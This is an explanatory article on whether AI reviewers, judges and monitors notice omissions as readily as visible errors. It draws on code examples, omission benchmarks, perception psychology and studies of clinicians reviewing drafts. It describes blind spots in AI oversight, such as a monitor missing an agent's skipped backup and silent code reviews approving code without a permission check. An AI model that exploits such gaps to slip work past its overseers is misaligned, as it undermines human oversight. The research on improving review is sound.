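# Can AI Overseers Notice What Is Absent Rather Than What Is Wrong?

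## What does it mean for a reviewer to miss an omission?

An AI overseer is a language model that reviews or monitors the work of people or other AI systems. Such models now check program code, clinical notes, written answers and the actions of other models. Any reviewer, human or machine, can miss an error in the work or fail to notice that something necessary was left out. Since 2025, several research groups have tested language models on missing material and found them worse at noticing it than at spotting visible errors.

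A few lines of software show the difference. A website lets people delete their accounts, and one function on its server carries out the deletion. The owner of an account may delete it, and so may an administrator, but nobody else. In this version the programmer got the permission check wrong:

```
function deleteAccount(request):
    user   = loggedInUser(request)
    target = request.accountId
    if user.id == target or user.role != "admin":
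        database.delete(target)
        log(user.id, "deleted", target)
```

The symbol `!=` means "is not equal to", and the programmer should have typed `==`, "is equal to". As the code stands, any ordinary user can delete anybody's account. In the next version the programmer forgot the check altogether:

```
function deleteAccount(request):
    user   = loggedInUser(request)
    target = request.accountId
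    database.delete(target)
    log(user.id, "deleted", target)
```

The damage is almost the same, since anyone with a login can delete any account. In the faulty check, though, a reviewer who knows the language can point to the wrong symbol and say what should replace it. In the function without a check, every line does what it appears to do. The function finds out who is logged in, reads the account number, deletes the account and records the deletion. Only a reader who expects a check before the deletion will notice the problem.

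Software security has separate names for a missing check and an incorrect one. MITRE's *CWE-862*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, covers products that perform no authorization check when someone tries to access a resource or carry out an action. *CWE-863* covers products that perform the check incorrectly. One example under CWE-862 is a bulletin-board program that makes people log in before it displays a private message but never confirms that the message is theirs to read. A reviewer looking for some kind of security check would find the login and might move on.

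An omission is something that should be in the reviewed work but is not. A commission is something in the work that is wrong, has been altered or should not be there. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the doctor's note leaves it out, the note contains an omission. Listing an allergy the patient never mentioned would be a commission. Alterations have features of both, because changing "penicillin" to "aspirin" removes a true statement and adds a false one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-drafted clinical notes, counts alterations as commissions. This makes sense for studying reviewers, because an alteration leaves wrong text for them to find.

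Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about answer keys in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. A reviewer can challenge an extra entry because it is written down, but finding a missing entry requires redoing the author's work.

The most worrying omissions are missing safeguards. A safeguard is a part of a system or plan meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a permission check, a test or an approval step. Ordinary use rarely exposes a missing one. The deletion function without a check works correctly when owners delete their own accounts, and the flaw appears only when somebody sends another person's account number.

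("Omission bias" in moral psychology, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, is a different subject.)

### When something absent is not missing

An absence counts as an omission only if the thing belonged there, and this is often less obvious than in the account-deletion example.

Something that looks missing may be somewhere else. Many web applications check permissions in shared code that handles each request before it reaches any particular function. A deletion function then needs no check of its own, but a reviewer who sees only that function can't tell whether the check is missing or happens elsewhere. Similarly, a team may have written an approval step into the wrong chapter of a plan, which is a fault of placement rather than an omission.

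A document may state the same fact more than once. When Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in their corrected clinical notes, they found 574 of them, about a third, in more than one place. If a sentence about a tender abdomen is removed from the examination section, the summary at the end may still mention it. They call what remains a trace, and they distinguish a fragment of the original statement from a full restatement under another heading. Whether the loss still counts as an omission depends on how people use the document, since a doctor who reads only the examination section will not find the fact.

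An author can also be right to leave something out. A good clinical note is shorter than the conversation it records. Fox and colleagues hold that a note should keep the core facts established in the consultation, but they acknowledge that this standard is stricter than good documentation requires. In code, MITRE warns that a tool that reports every missing authorization check will raise false positives, because some functions are open to every user by design. For example, a page that displays a shop's opening hours needs no permission check.

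Even when everyone agrees that something is absent, they may disagree about how much it matters. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the models agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models working from a written rubric reached 0.66. Saying that a reviewer missed an omission therefore relies on an earlier judgement that the item belonged in the work, and the people who made that judgement must be able to defend it.

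### What the reviewer can compare the work with

That earlier judgement comes from a reference, which is whatever the reviewer compares the work with. The reference may be a complete original, a source the work is based on, or only a norm about what such work should contain.

A reviewer who has the complete original can compare it with the shortened text. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested language models this way in *AbsenceBench*, using poems, sequences of numbers and changes to program code. A model might be given the sequence 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy 117, 125, 129, and have to answer 121. The original contains every item that belongs in the copy, in the same words. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could do the whole task.

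Omissions can be hard to spot even when the reviewer has the source. Someone who checks a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation has all the facts, but the note is supposed to be shorter than the transcript and to use different words. The reviewer must decide which facts should have been kept and then recognise them in their new wording ("I can't catch my breath on the stairs" becomes "exertional dyspnoea"). The note should also leave out small talk, so a plain comparison of the two texts would turn up hundreds of irrelevant differences.

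When a reviewer has only a norm to check against, no text contains the missing item. Someone who reads the deletion function cold is in this position, because they see no mention of a permission check. They have to know to expect one, either from general knowledge of how such functions work or from a policy that administrators and owners may delete accounts, and they have to think of it at the right moment.

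The task gets harder in that order because the reviewer has to supply more of the answer. A reviewer with the original only has to compare, while one with a source also has to handle selection and translation. A reviewer with only a norm has to produce the list of required things as well. Fu and colleagues warn that showing a model both versions may overstate how well it would do without the original, and that a model that solved their benchmark would not necessarily handle omissions well in general. The order of difficulty comes from reasoning about the task, though, and it can fail in particular cases. Noticing that a letter has no signature needs only a norm and is surely easier than finding one lost line in a thousand-line poem, even with the original to compare.

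What a reviewer sees can matter more than how capable it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looked up three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that it could not determine the cost from them, even though one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A model that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer and quoted the figures. Human annotators had classed the error as a contradiction of the source, which makes it a commission, but the same problem applies to omissions, because a reviewer that has never seen the price range has little reason to notice that it is missing.

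### AI reviewers, judges and monitors

An AI reviewer is a language model asked to find faults in a piece of work, such as a proposed change to a program or a draft report. When it returns a score or a verdict instead, researchers usually call it a judge. A monitor watches the actions of an agent, which is a model that can run commands, edit files or send messages on its own. Omissions come up in all of these jobs. For example, a monitor reading an agent's log can see the command that wiped a database, but it can notice that a backup is missing only if it knows one should have come first.

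People increasingly rely on these checks because models produce so much of the work. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of a program. GitHub considers this figure a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect.

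Models also do much of the reviewing. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, the company's AI reviewer accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and over 12,000 organizations ran it on every pull request. In August GitHub (2026) extended it to pull requests that bots write, including those from the company's own coding agent. In a survey covered by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% of the engineers and engineering leaders who responded said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

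GitHub reports that its tool makes no comment in 29% of reviews, and defends this by saying that "silence is better than noise". That is probably true for a busy developer, but a silent review of the deletion function without a permission check would look exactly like a silent review of sound code, and the developer would merge both.

There is direct evidence from medicine that omissions make up much of what a reviewer should catch. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft notes on it. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of such notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. A reviewer that caught every false statement in these notes but no omissions would miss most of the errors. Chen and colleagues observe that models also write the tests, answer keys and rubrics used to determine what counts as correct for other systems. If an answer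 key has a gap, a right answer can be marked wrong.

### Detection, false alarms and F1

Suppose a team gives a reviewer 100 functions that lack a necessary permission check and 100 sound ones. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, so if it flags 30 of the faulty functions, the rate is 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, so if it flags 10 of the sound functions, the rate is 10%. Researchers often delete the check themselves, which is called planting an omission, so that they know which functions are faulty. If they keep the intact version, they can also test whether the reviewer scores the faulty one lower.

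Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer that flags everything detects every omission. One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 31.8% of the complete notes. Another judge was a much better reviewer despite its slightly lower detection rate, because it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and only 6.2% of the complete ones.

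False alarms matter more when omissions are rare. If only 20 functions in 1,000 lack a check they need, the reviewer with the 30% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate will find 6 of them and wrongly flag 98 sound ones. A developer who has to read about 16 mistaken warnings for every correct one will soon stop reading them. A flag can also count as a success for the wrong reason. If researchers record only whether the reviewer flagged a document, a complaint about punctuation counts the same as one that names the missing allergy.

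For tasks in which the reviewer has to list the missing items, researchers often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (here the share of true items found) and precision (the share of reported items that are true):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing from a poem and a model reports eight, six of them correctly, its recall is 0.60, its precision is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high score by doing well on one at the expense of the other. Fu and colleagues chose F1 because a model could reach perfect recall on their test by copying out the entire original. For a 100-line poem with ten lines missing, copying everything would give a precision of 0.10 and an F1 score of 0.18.

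## Do people notice absences less easily than presences?

In laboratory experiments, an absence is usually harder to learn from and slower to find than a presence. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, first with pigeons and later with people. The size of the difference varies widely, and a few experiments found no difference or the opposite. The experiments also test different abilities, such as learning a rule from examples or seeing a shape on a screen. Some ask people to judge an incomplete list or description, which is much closer to reviewing a document.

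### Learning that an absence matters

*A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature* (Looney and Griffin, 1978) describes the experiment by Jenkins and Sainsbury that started this research in 1969. Pigeons faced a lit key, a small disc they could peck. For one group, a black dot appeared on the key only in trials that could end with food. For the other group, the dot appeared only in trials without food. The dot was equally informative to both groups, but the first group learned to tell the trials apart much better. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

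One explanation, from Hearst and Jenkins, is that a pigeon pecks at whatever best predicts food. If half of all trials end with food, the lit key, which appears on every trial, is followed by food half the time. When the dot means food, food always follows it, so the bird pecks at the dot and loses interest in a key without one. When the dot means no food, the lit key is still the best predictor, so the bird keeps pecking on every trial.

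On this account the difficulty depends on the layout of the signals, and Looney and Griffin found that it does. They trained four groups of five pigeons, using a green light instead of the plain key and a tone instead of the dot, since a bird can miss a dot by looking away but not a tone. When the tone came just before the light, the usual effect appeared. Birds for which the tone meant food needed an average of 4.8 daily sessions to learn the difference, against 8.6 for birds for which it meant no food. When the tone and the light came together, the effect reversed. Birds for which the tone meant food pecked very little, two of them hardly at all, while those for which it meant no food learned in 7.6 sessions.

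Adults show the effect too. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes a 1980 study by Newman, Wolff and Hearst in which people saw cards with four symbols each, such as a triangle, a square, a circle and a star. They guessed whether each card was "good" and then learned the answer. People needed an average of 17.8 trials to discover the rule when the good cards were those with a triangle, and 62.9 when the good cards were those without one. The second rule is just as simple, since every bad card had a triangle, but people apparently studied the good cards, where the triangle never appeared.

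McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, found a similar difference when the signal was a pair of matching letters. Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom demonstration with pairs of numbers. Most students learn the positive version within ten trials, but almost nobody learns the negative version within twenty.

The effect can also be much smaller. Rassin describes an experiment by Richardson and Massel in which each person solved both kinds of problem, taking an average of 39 trials when the clue was a symbol's presence and 59 when it was a symbol's absence. The effect disappeared when people learned a positive rule first and then a negative rule about the same symbol, presumably because they already knew which symbol to watch. Rassin's own test had ten pages, each with ten groups of symbols, and students had to work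 out when a picture of a cat would appear among them. The 82 students solved an average of 2.93 of the five positive problems and 2.52 of the five negative ones. Only 40% of them did better on the positive problems, while 20% did better on the negative ones.

The format may explain part of the gap between these studies. Rassin points out that to identify an absent symbol, a person has to recall which symbols were there before. Newman's participants judged cards one after another and had to rely on memory, while Rassin's students had all ten examples on one page and unlimited time. But Rassin acknowledges that nobody has properly tested the explanations for the effect.

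All of these experiments test how people learn a rule from feedback, but a reviewer usually knows the rules before opening the document. The experiments are therefore more relevant to how reviewers learn what a good document contains than to how they check one. A trainee who learned to review clinical notes only from examples marked good or bad might soon learn that a wrong dose makes a note bad, but take much longer to learn that leaving out an allergy does too.

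### Searching for the item that lacks something

Absences are harder to find than presences even when people know exactly what to look for. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, asked eight students to look for one odd circle among others on a card. In one condition, the target had a short vertical line through its bottom edge and the other circles were plain. In the other condition, the target was plain and the other circles had the line. Each card held 1, 6 or 12 circles, and half of the cards had no target. The students pressed one key if they saw the target and another if they didn't.

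Psychologists summarise this kind of result with a search slope, which is the time each extra item on the card adds to the response. If somebody takes 500 milliseconds with one item and 610 with twelve, the eleven extra items added 110 milliseconds, so the slope is 10 milliseconds per item. A slope close to zero means that the target "pops out", however many other items surround it.

The circle with a line popped out. When students searched for it, each additional shape on the card added an average of 4.0 milliseconds if the target was there and 2.9 if it wasn't. When they searched for the plain circle, each additional shape added 19.7 milliseconds if it was there and 38.9 if it wasn't. Going from 1 to 12 shapes therefore delayed the students by about 44 milliseconds in finding the circle with a line and about 217 in finding the circle without a line. They also missed the plain circle on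 13.9% of the twelve-shape cards that contained it, while every other error rate was below 4%.

The slopes for the plain circle suggest that the students checked the shapes one at a time. When the target was there, they would find it about halfway through on average, but they had to check the whole card to say that it was absent, which would take about twice as long per item. Treisman and Souther's explanation is that early vision registers simple features, such as lines, across the whole scene at once. Viewers can therefore detect the only circle with a line from any sign of a line, but when eleven circles have lines, they have to search for the one without.

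A missing piece can create a visible feature. The letter C is an O with a piece missing, but it has two loose ends that the O lacks, and Treisman and Souther concluded that the visual system registers line ends directly. Some omissions in documents also leave a visible mark, such as an empty box labelled "Allergies" or a numbered list that goes from 3 to 5. An allergy omitted from a clinical note in continuous prose leaves no visible gap.

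The timings have little bearing on reading, since people read a document line by line anyway. The experiment is more relevant to a reviewer who scans forty similar functions for the one without a permission check and will probably have to examine each of them. But that reviewer has already decided what the target lacks, a decision Treisman and Souther made for their students.

Less evidence is available about reviewers who compare two versions of something. Murakoshi, Hisa and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Functioning of Retrieval/Comparison Processing in Detection of the Presence and Absence*, showed 20 students a set of red and green bars for a fifth of a second, then again after an equally short pause. In one task, the students said whether a single bar had changed colour. In the other, most or all of the bars changed, and the students said whether one had stayed the same. They did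 worse on the second task, but only because of false alarms. With six or ten bars, they detected a lone unchanged bar about as often as a lone changed one, but they more often reported an unchanged bar when there was none. No bar appeared or vanished, so the results can't show whether someone who checks a copy against the original will overlook a deleted line more often than an added one.

### Inferring that something is absent

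A line that is missing from a card sends no light to the eye. *Stage 2 Registered Report* (Mazor, Moran and Fleming, 2021) describes a common account in which people conclude that something is absent by reasoning that they would have seen it if it had been there. On this account, the conclusion is only as good as their estimate of their own attention.

Suppose that 50 of 100 notes mention an allergy, and that a reader who skims them notices 60% of the mentions. The reader will find no mention in the 50 notes without one and in 20 of the notes with one, so they will be right in 50 of those 70 cases, or 71%. For a careful reader who notices 95% of the mentions, the figure is about 95%. A skimming reader who thinks they read carefully will accuse authors of omissions they didn't commit. But this reasoning applies only once the reader has wondered about allergies, and many omissions probably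 go unnoticed because the reader never thinks to check for them.

Expectations ought to influence whether people notice an absence. Improbable Research's *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2016) quotes the psychologists Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater, whose Bayesian analysis predicts that the less probable an absence is, the more people will notice it. A clinic note that lists no allergies should stand out if nearly every other note from the clinic lists them, but the omission means little if only a few do.

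Mazor and colleagues wanted to know how general the difficulty with absence is. People trying to detect a faint image are slower and less confident when they report it absent than when they report it present, and their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. This may be because the mind treats absence as the default and looks for evidence against it. If so, the same pattern should appear whenever one of two things departs from a default, even if the default is only what people are used to seeing.

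Mazor and colleagues tested this in a registered report, committing to their predictions and analysis before they collected the data. In each of six online experiments, at least 106 people saw one of two shapes for 50 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that masked it. They then said which shape it was and how confident they felt. The researchers chose pairs of shapes that earlier research had found to produce a search asymmetry. They predicted that people would be faster and more confident when they reported the shape that had the feature or broke the expectation, and that confidence would be a better guide to accuracy for those answers.

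In the table, the shape with the predicted advantage comes first in each pair. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

| Pair | Difference in confidence (0–1 scale) | Speed of answers for the first shape | Confidence as a guide to accuracy (first / second) |
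|---|---|---|---|
| Q and O | +0.11 | 37 ms faster | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| C and O | +0.05 | no reliable difference | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Tilted and vertical line | +0.12 | 68 ms faster | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Curved and straight line | +0.12 | 51 ms faster | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| Cube seen from below and from above | 0.00 | no reliable difference | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| Reversed and normal N | −0.04 | 30 ms slower | 0.71 / 0.71 |
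| Striped pattern in noise and noise alone (added later) | +0.20 | 124 ms faster | 0.75 / 0.68 |

The predictions about speed and confidence mostly held for the first four pairs, which differ in a visible feature. They failed for the cubes and the letter N, which differ in what people expect to see, and people were quicker and more confident with the normal N. The prediction about how well confidence tracks accuracy failed in all six planned experiments. The Q had a small advantage, but no larger than a standard statistical model would predict, and the result for C and O was the opposite of the prediction. Mazor and colleagues then ran the seventh experiment to check that their method could detect the effect, and every prediction held.

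They concluded that the difficulty with absence probably arises at a low level of vision rather than from a general habit of treating absence as the default. This weakens any argument that applies the results of visual experiments directly to document review. Of the seven pairs, the cubes and reversed letters are the closest to a document that departs from what its reader expects, and the pattern didn't hold for them. The experiments also used 50-millisecond flashes, while a reviewer can reread the page.

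### Judging an incomplete list

The evidence from judgement tasks doesn't depend on quick perception. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into categories. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, regard such trees as essential for working out how likely a complex system is to fail. In an experiment first published in 1978, they tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

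*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Some saw the full version, which had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a version with three of the named branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch they could see.

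Students with the full tree put 7.8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and a combined 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches put about 16 under "all other problems", but would have put 46.8 there if they had fully allowed for the missing branches. They assigned about four-fifths of the missing branches' failures to the branches that remained. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete safety analysis might likewise make a system look safer than it is.

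Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did almost as badly as the students. Mechanics know that cars have ignition systems, so ignorance can't explain the result.

Psychologists have disagreed about why people give too little weight to causes left out of a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation, which Slovic and colleagues favoured, is that people don't think of causes that aren't on the page. The ambiguity explanation is that the branches overlap, so someone whose tree has no ignition branch might remember the ignition but count it under "other engine problems" or the battery. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree, since they may reasonably assume that an expert would have listed the main causes.

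The wording of the task gives the credibility explanation some support. The instructions warned that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but they also described the visible branches as the "major" ones, even for students who had only three. Anyone who took this literally would have put a small number under "all other problems". Participants who did so were following misleading instructions, so it would be unfair to say they had failed to notice anything.

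If reviewers miss omissions mainly because of availability, they need help thinking of what is missing. If the main cause is credibility, it may be enough to tell them that the author could have left out something important. An AI-drafted document with confident headings may well encourage the same kind of trust, though none of these experiments tested that.

Knowledge seems to help somewhat. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though they still didn't allow fully for the missing branches. This is a little more encouraging than the result for the mechanics. Neither study tested how well professionals find omissions in their actual work, because participants only distributed numbers among the categories they had and weren't asked to look for gaps and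 name them.

### Judging an incomplete description

Consumer researchers have studied a similar problem called omission neglect, in which people judge a product as if its description were complete when it leaves out something important. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research, which owes much to Sanbonmatsu and Kardes. People who see one product on its own often form strong, confident opinions about it, although in theory people who know little about a product should hold moderate opinions with low confidence. Some don't notice that anything is missing, while others assume that the missing attributes are like the ones described, so that a beautiful product must also work well.

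In an experiment by Mantel and colleagues, 39 students read about a pen with four good features, such as writing smoothly and not skipping. They then rated eight features, including four that the description had never mentioned, such as smear-proof ink. Students in a neutral mood rated the unmentioned features 5.1 out of 7 on average, not far below the 5.8 they gave the features they had read about. They seem to have assumed that a good pen is good in every way. But the scale ran from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", so some students may have meant only that smear-proof ink would be good to have.

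The experiment was designed to test the effect of mood. The other students had first done a word-association task with pleasant words, meant to cheer them up, and they rated the unmentioned points only 4.3. Their interest in buying the pen was 3.8 out of 7, against 5.0 in the neutral group. Mantel and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a sign that the cheerful students had noticed the gaps. This evidence is indirect and comes from a small group, but later experiments in the same paper make it more convincing. When the decision was important, people in a good mood also wanted more information about the product, and good mood lowered interest only in products with an incomplete description.

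Omission neglect is not inevitable. People who know a type of product well have their own criteria for it, so an experienced cyclist reading a bicycle advertisement may look for the weight and notice that it is missing. Researchers can also reduce omission neglect by alerting people to the missing attributes, which is called cueing. According to Mantel and colleagues, cueing is effective enough that researchers often include a cued group as a standard of comparison. Its effectiveness also fits Richardson and Massel's learning experiment, in which people had no special trouble with an absence once they knew which symbol to watch.

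Of all the participants in these experiments, these shoppers are the most like a reviewer who has only a norm to check against. But a reviewer has been asked to find faults, so the neglect may be weaker in a real review. A question such as "Does this note record the patient's allergies?" would be the equivalent of a cue, and a reader can answer it by looking. Such a question helps only with omissions that someone has anticipated.

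## Do professional human reviewers miss omissions more than errors?

Doctors and other professionals miss many omissions when they review documents, but the evidence is mixed on whether they miss omissions more often than other errors. The few studies that include both mostly report similar detection rates. Some writers on AI in medicine still assume a difference. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), for example, suggests that clinicians who review AI-drafted notes may be less likely to notice missing information than wrong information.

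### Doctors checking AI-drafted replies

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted both errors and omissions in the same task. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area for a simulation. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts were faulty.

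Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults in the four drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave only general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

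The researchers classed the faults as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each fault, so detection rates ranged from 25% to 35%. Fox and colleagues conclude that doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and that the weakness they found in AI judges may not affect human reviewers. Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis, which is at the bottom of the range, but the range is narrow. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

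The study is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Its 20 doctors each reviewed two drafts with omissions and two with inaccuracies, so there are only 40 reviews of each kind, and the margin of error on the difference between the two miss rates is about 20 percentage points. The study also didn't match the faults for difficulty or importance. A doctor might overlook a misspelled medicine but notice that a draft fails to mention a sick child, which could hide a general tendency to miss omissions.

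The ketoacidosis draft also combined an omission with an error. It lacked the urgent warning, but it included advice about stomach viruses that a doctor who suspected diabetes could see was wrong. A better test would be a reply with good advice throughout that lacked one necessary warning.

Many of the doctors may not have read the drafts critically. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of them sent the faulty drafts unedited. That is seven to nine doctors, more than half of those who missed a typical fault. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. In addition, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. A reviewer who only glances at a draft before approving it will miss both errors and omissions, so a study with many such reviewers can't reveal much about the difference between them.

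### Why published detection rates range from 25% to 92%

Other studies report much higher detection rates. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures for human reviewers, which range from about a quarter of omissions in Biro's study to 92% for one radiologist. The tasks differed in what the reviewer could see and how much evidence of the omission remained on the page.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the source consultation transcripts or hospital records. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences missing from each summary and then edited it. In 38 unassisted reviews, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%. All three were co-authors of the paper, had the source available and were explicitly told to look for missing content, so a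 busy doctor would probably find fewer omissions.

The 50.4% may overstate how well the clinicians detected omissions. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15.2% of those were omissions according to the answer key. The sources in the two collections average 52 and 115 sentences, so the clinicians marked roughly a third of a typical source. Marking that many sentences at random would have found about a third of the omissions.

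But some of their apparent mistakes may be disagreements about what the summary needed to include. GPT-5 wrote the answer key, and in one of the paper's examples it counted the doctor's remark that a patient had no vision problems as an important omission. When two clinicians independently labelled a sample of documents, their lists of omissions agreed with an F1 score of 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for consultations. The key agreed with the clinicians somewhat less well, at 0.80 and 0.66.

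The clinicians also removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that the source didn't support. That is close to the 50.4% for omissions, but rewriting an unsupported sentence is a different task from highlighting a missing one, so the two figures can't show which fault is easier to notice.

Radiology gives a more even comparison. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 of 100 reports and gave all 100 to 12 radiologists. In total, the radiologists found 89 of a possible 144 omissions (61.8%) and 60 of a possible 96 insertions of wrong words (62.5%). Individual radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the omissions.

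Detection rates varied with experience. The four senior radiologists found 75% of the omissions and 88% of the insertions, as the laboratory research would predict. The four attending radiologists, who rank below them, found 67% of the omissions and 59% of the insertions, and the four residents, who were still in training, found 44% and 41%. The set contained only 12 omissions and eight insertions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

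These omissions were also unusually visible. In one of the paper's examples, the findings describe fluid in the sinuses but the impression reads "normal study". In another, the word "no" is missing from "no fracture", which leaves a false statement in the report. A radiologist can catch both by checking whether the parts of the report agree.

*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used errors that radiologists had made in their ordinary work. Two junior and two senior radiologists read 200 reports, half of them without errors. The errors included 32 omissions and 19 additions. On average, the radiologists found about 73% of the omissions and 78% of the additions, but two did better on omissions and two on additions. One found 56% of the omissions and 89% of the additions, while another found 81% and 53%.

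Expertise made a large difference. Two readers who weren't physicians found only 20% of the omissions on average and 32% of the additions. They found 48% of the location errors, such as swapping left for right, which a careful reader can often spot without medical training.

Zhou and colleagues excluded any report whose errors could be verified only by looking at the scan again. This rules out cases where the radiologist never mentioned a tumour visible on the scan. A reviewer who reads only the text is most likely to miss this sort of omission, because it leaves no trace in the report.

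| Material and reviewers | What the reviewers could check it against | Omissions found | Wrong content found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies, 20 doctors | The patient's message and medical knowledge | 25–35% | 25–35% |
| AI summaries, 3 clinicians | The full source | 50% | 47% (removed or rewritten) |
| Radiology reports with planted errors, 12 radiologists | The rest of the report | 62% | 63% |
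| Radiology reports with real errors, 4 radiologists | The rest of the report | 73% | 78% |

Reviewers caught omissions most often when the evidence was in the same short report, and least often when doctors had to recognise a dangerous illness and realise that the draft didn't deal with it. Detection rates for clinicians who could search the full source fell in between. The tasks also differed in purpose, since Biro's doctors were answering patients while the others were looking for faults. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

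Some other published figures don't show whether reviewers miss omissions more than errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a study by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, and attendings and residents caught 80.0%. These totals combine omissions with insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. MEDEC, a medical test that Fox and colleagues also cite, contains only commissions. On that test, one doctor judged correctly whether a document contained an error 81% of the time, and another did so 69% of the time.

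The similar rates in the table are weak evidence that professionals generally catch omissions as well as other errors, because most of the omissions came with a contradiction, wrong advice or a source to search. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice that a fact is missing from its proper place in a document when it still appears elsewhere.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

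Software engineers have tested whether guidance helps reviewers find missing content. Before writing a large program, they often write a requirements specification, which sets out what the program must do. Several reviewers then inspect it for faults. A specification for a water tank might, for example, say when the alarm must sound but omit what should happen if the sensor fails.

In the 1990s, Porter, Votta and Basili compared three ways of reading such documents. Ad hoc reviewers had no set method, checklist reviewers had a list of general questions, and scenario reviewers each followed a procedure for finding one class of fault. One scenario covered missing or ambiguous functions, and another covered incorrect ones. For the water tank, a reviewer might list every input and then look for what the document requires if that input fails.

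Porter reports in a summary on a University of Maryland page that reviewers who used scenarios were better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding others. Reviewers who used checklists did no better than ad hoc reviewers. A checklist question such as "Are all the necessary functions described?" may just restate the problem, whereas a scenario makes the reviewer work out what the functions are. But the scenario for missing functions also covered ambiguous ones, so its success doesn't show how much it helped reviewers find omissions alone.

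The participants in the original experiment were students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated it with professionals, and several other groups ran their own versions. Porter describes the replications as consistent with the original findings, but Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, report partly different results, with no evidence that scenarios improved performance. They had trouble adapting the original team's materials to participants with a different culture and different skills, which may or may not explain the disagreement.

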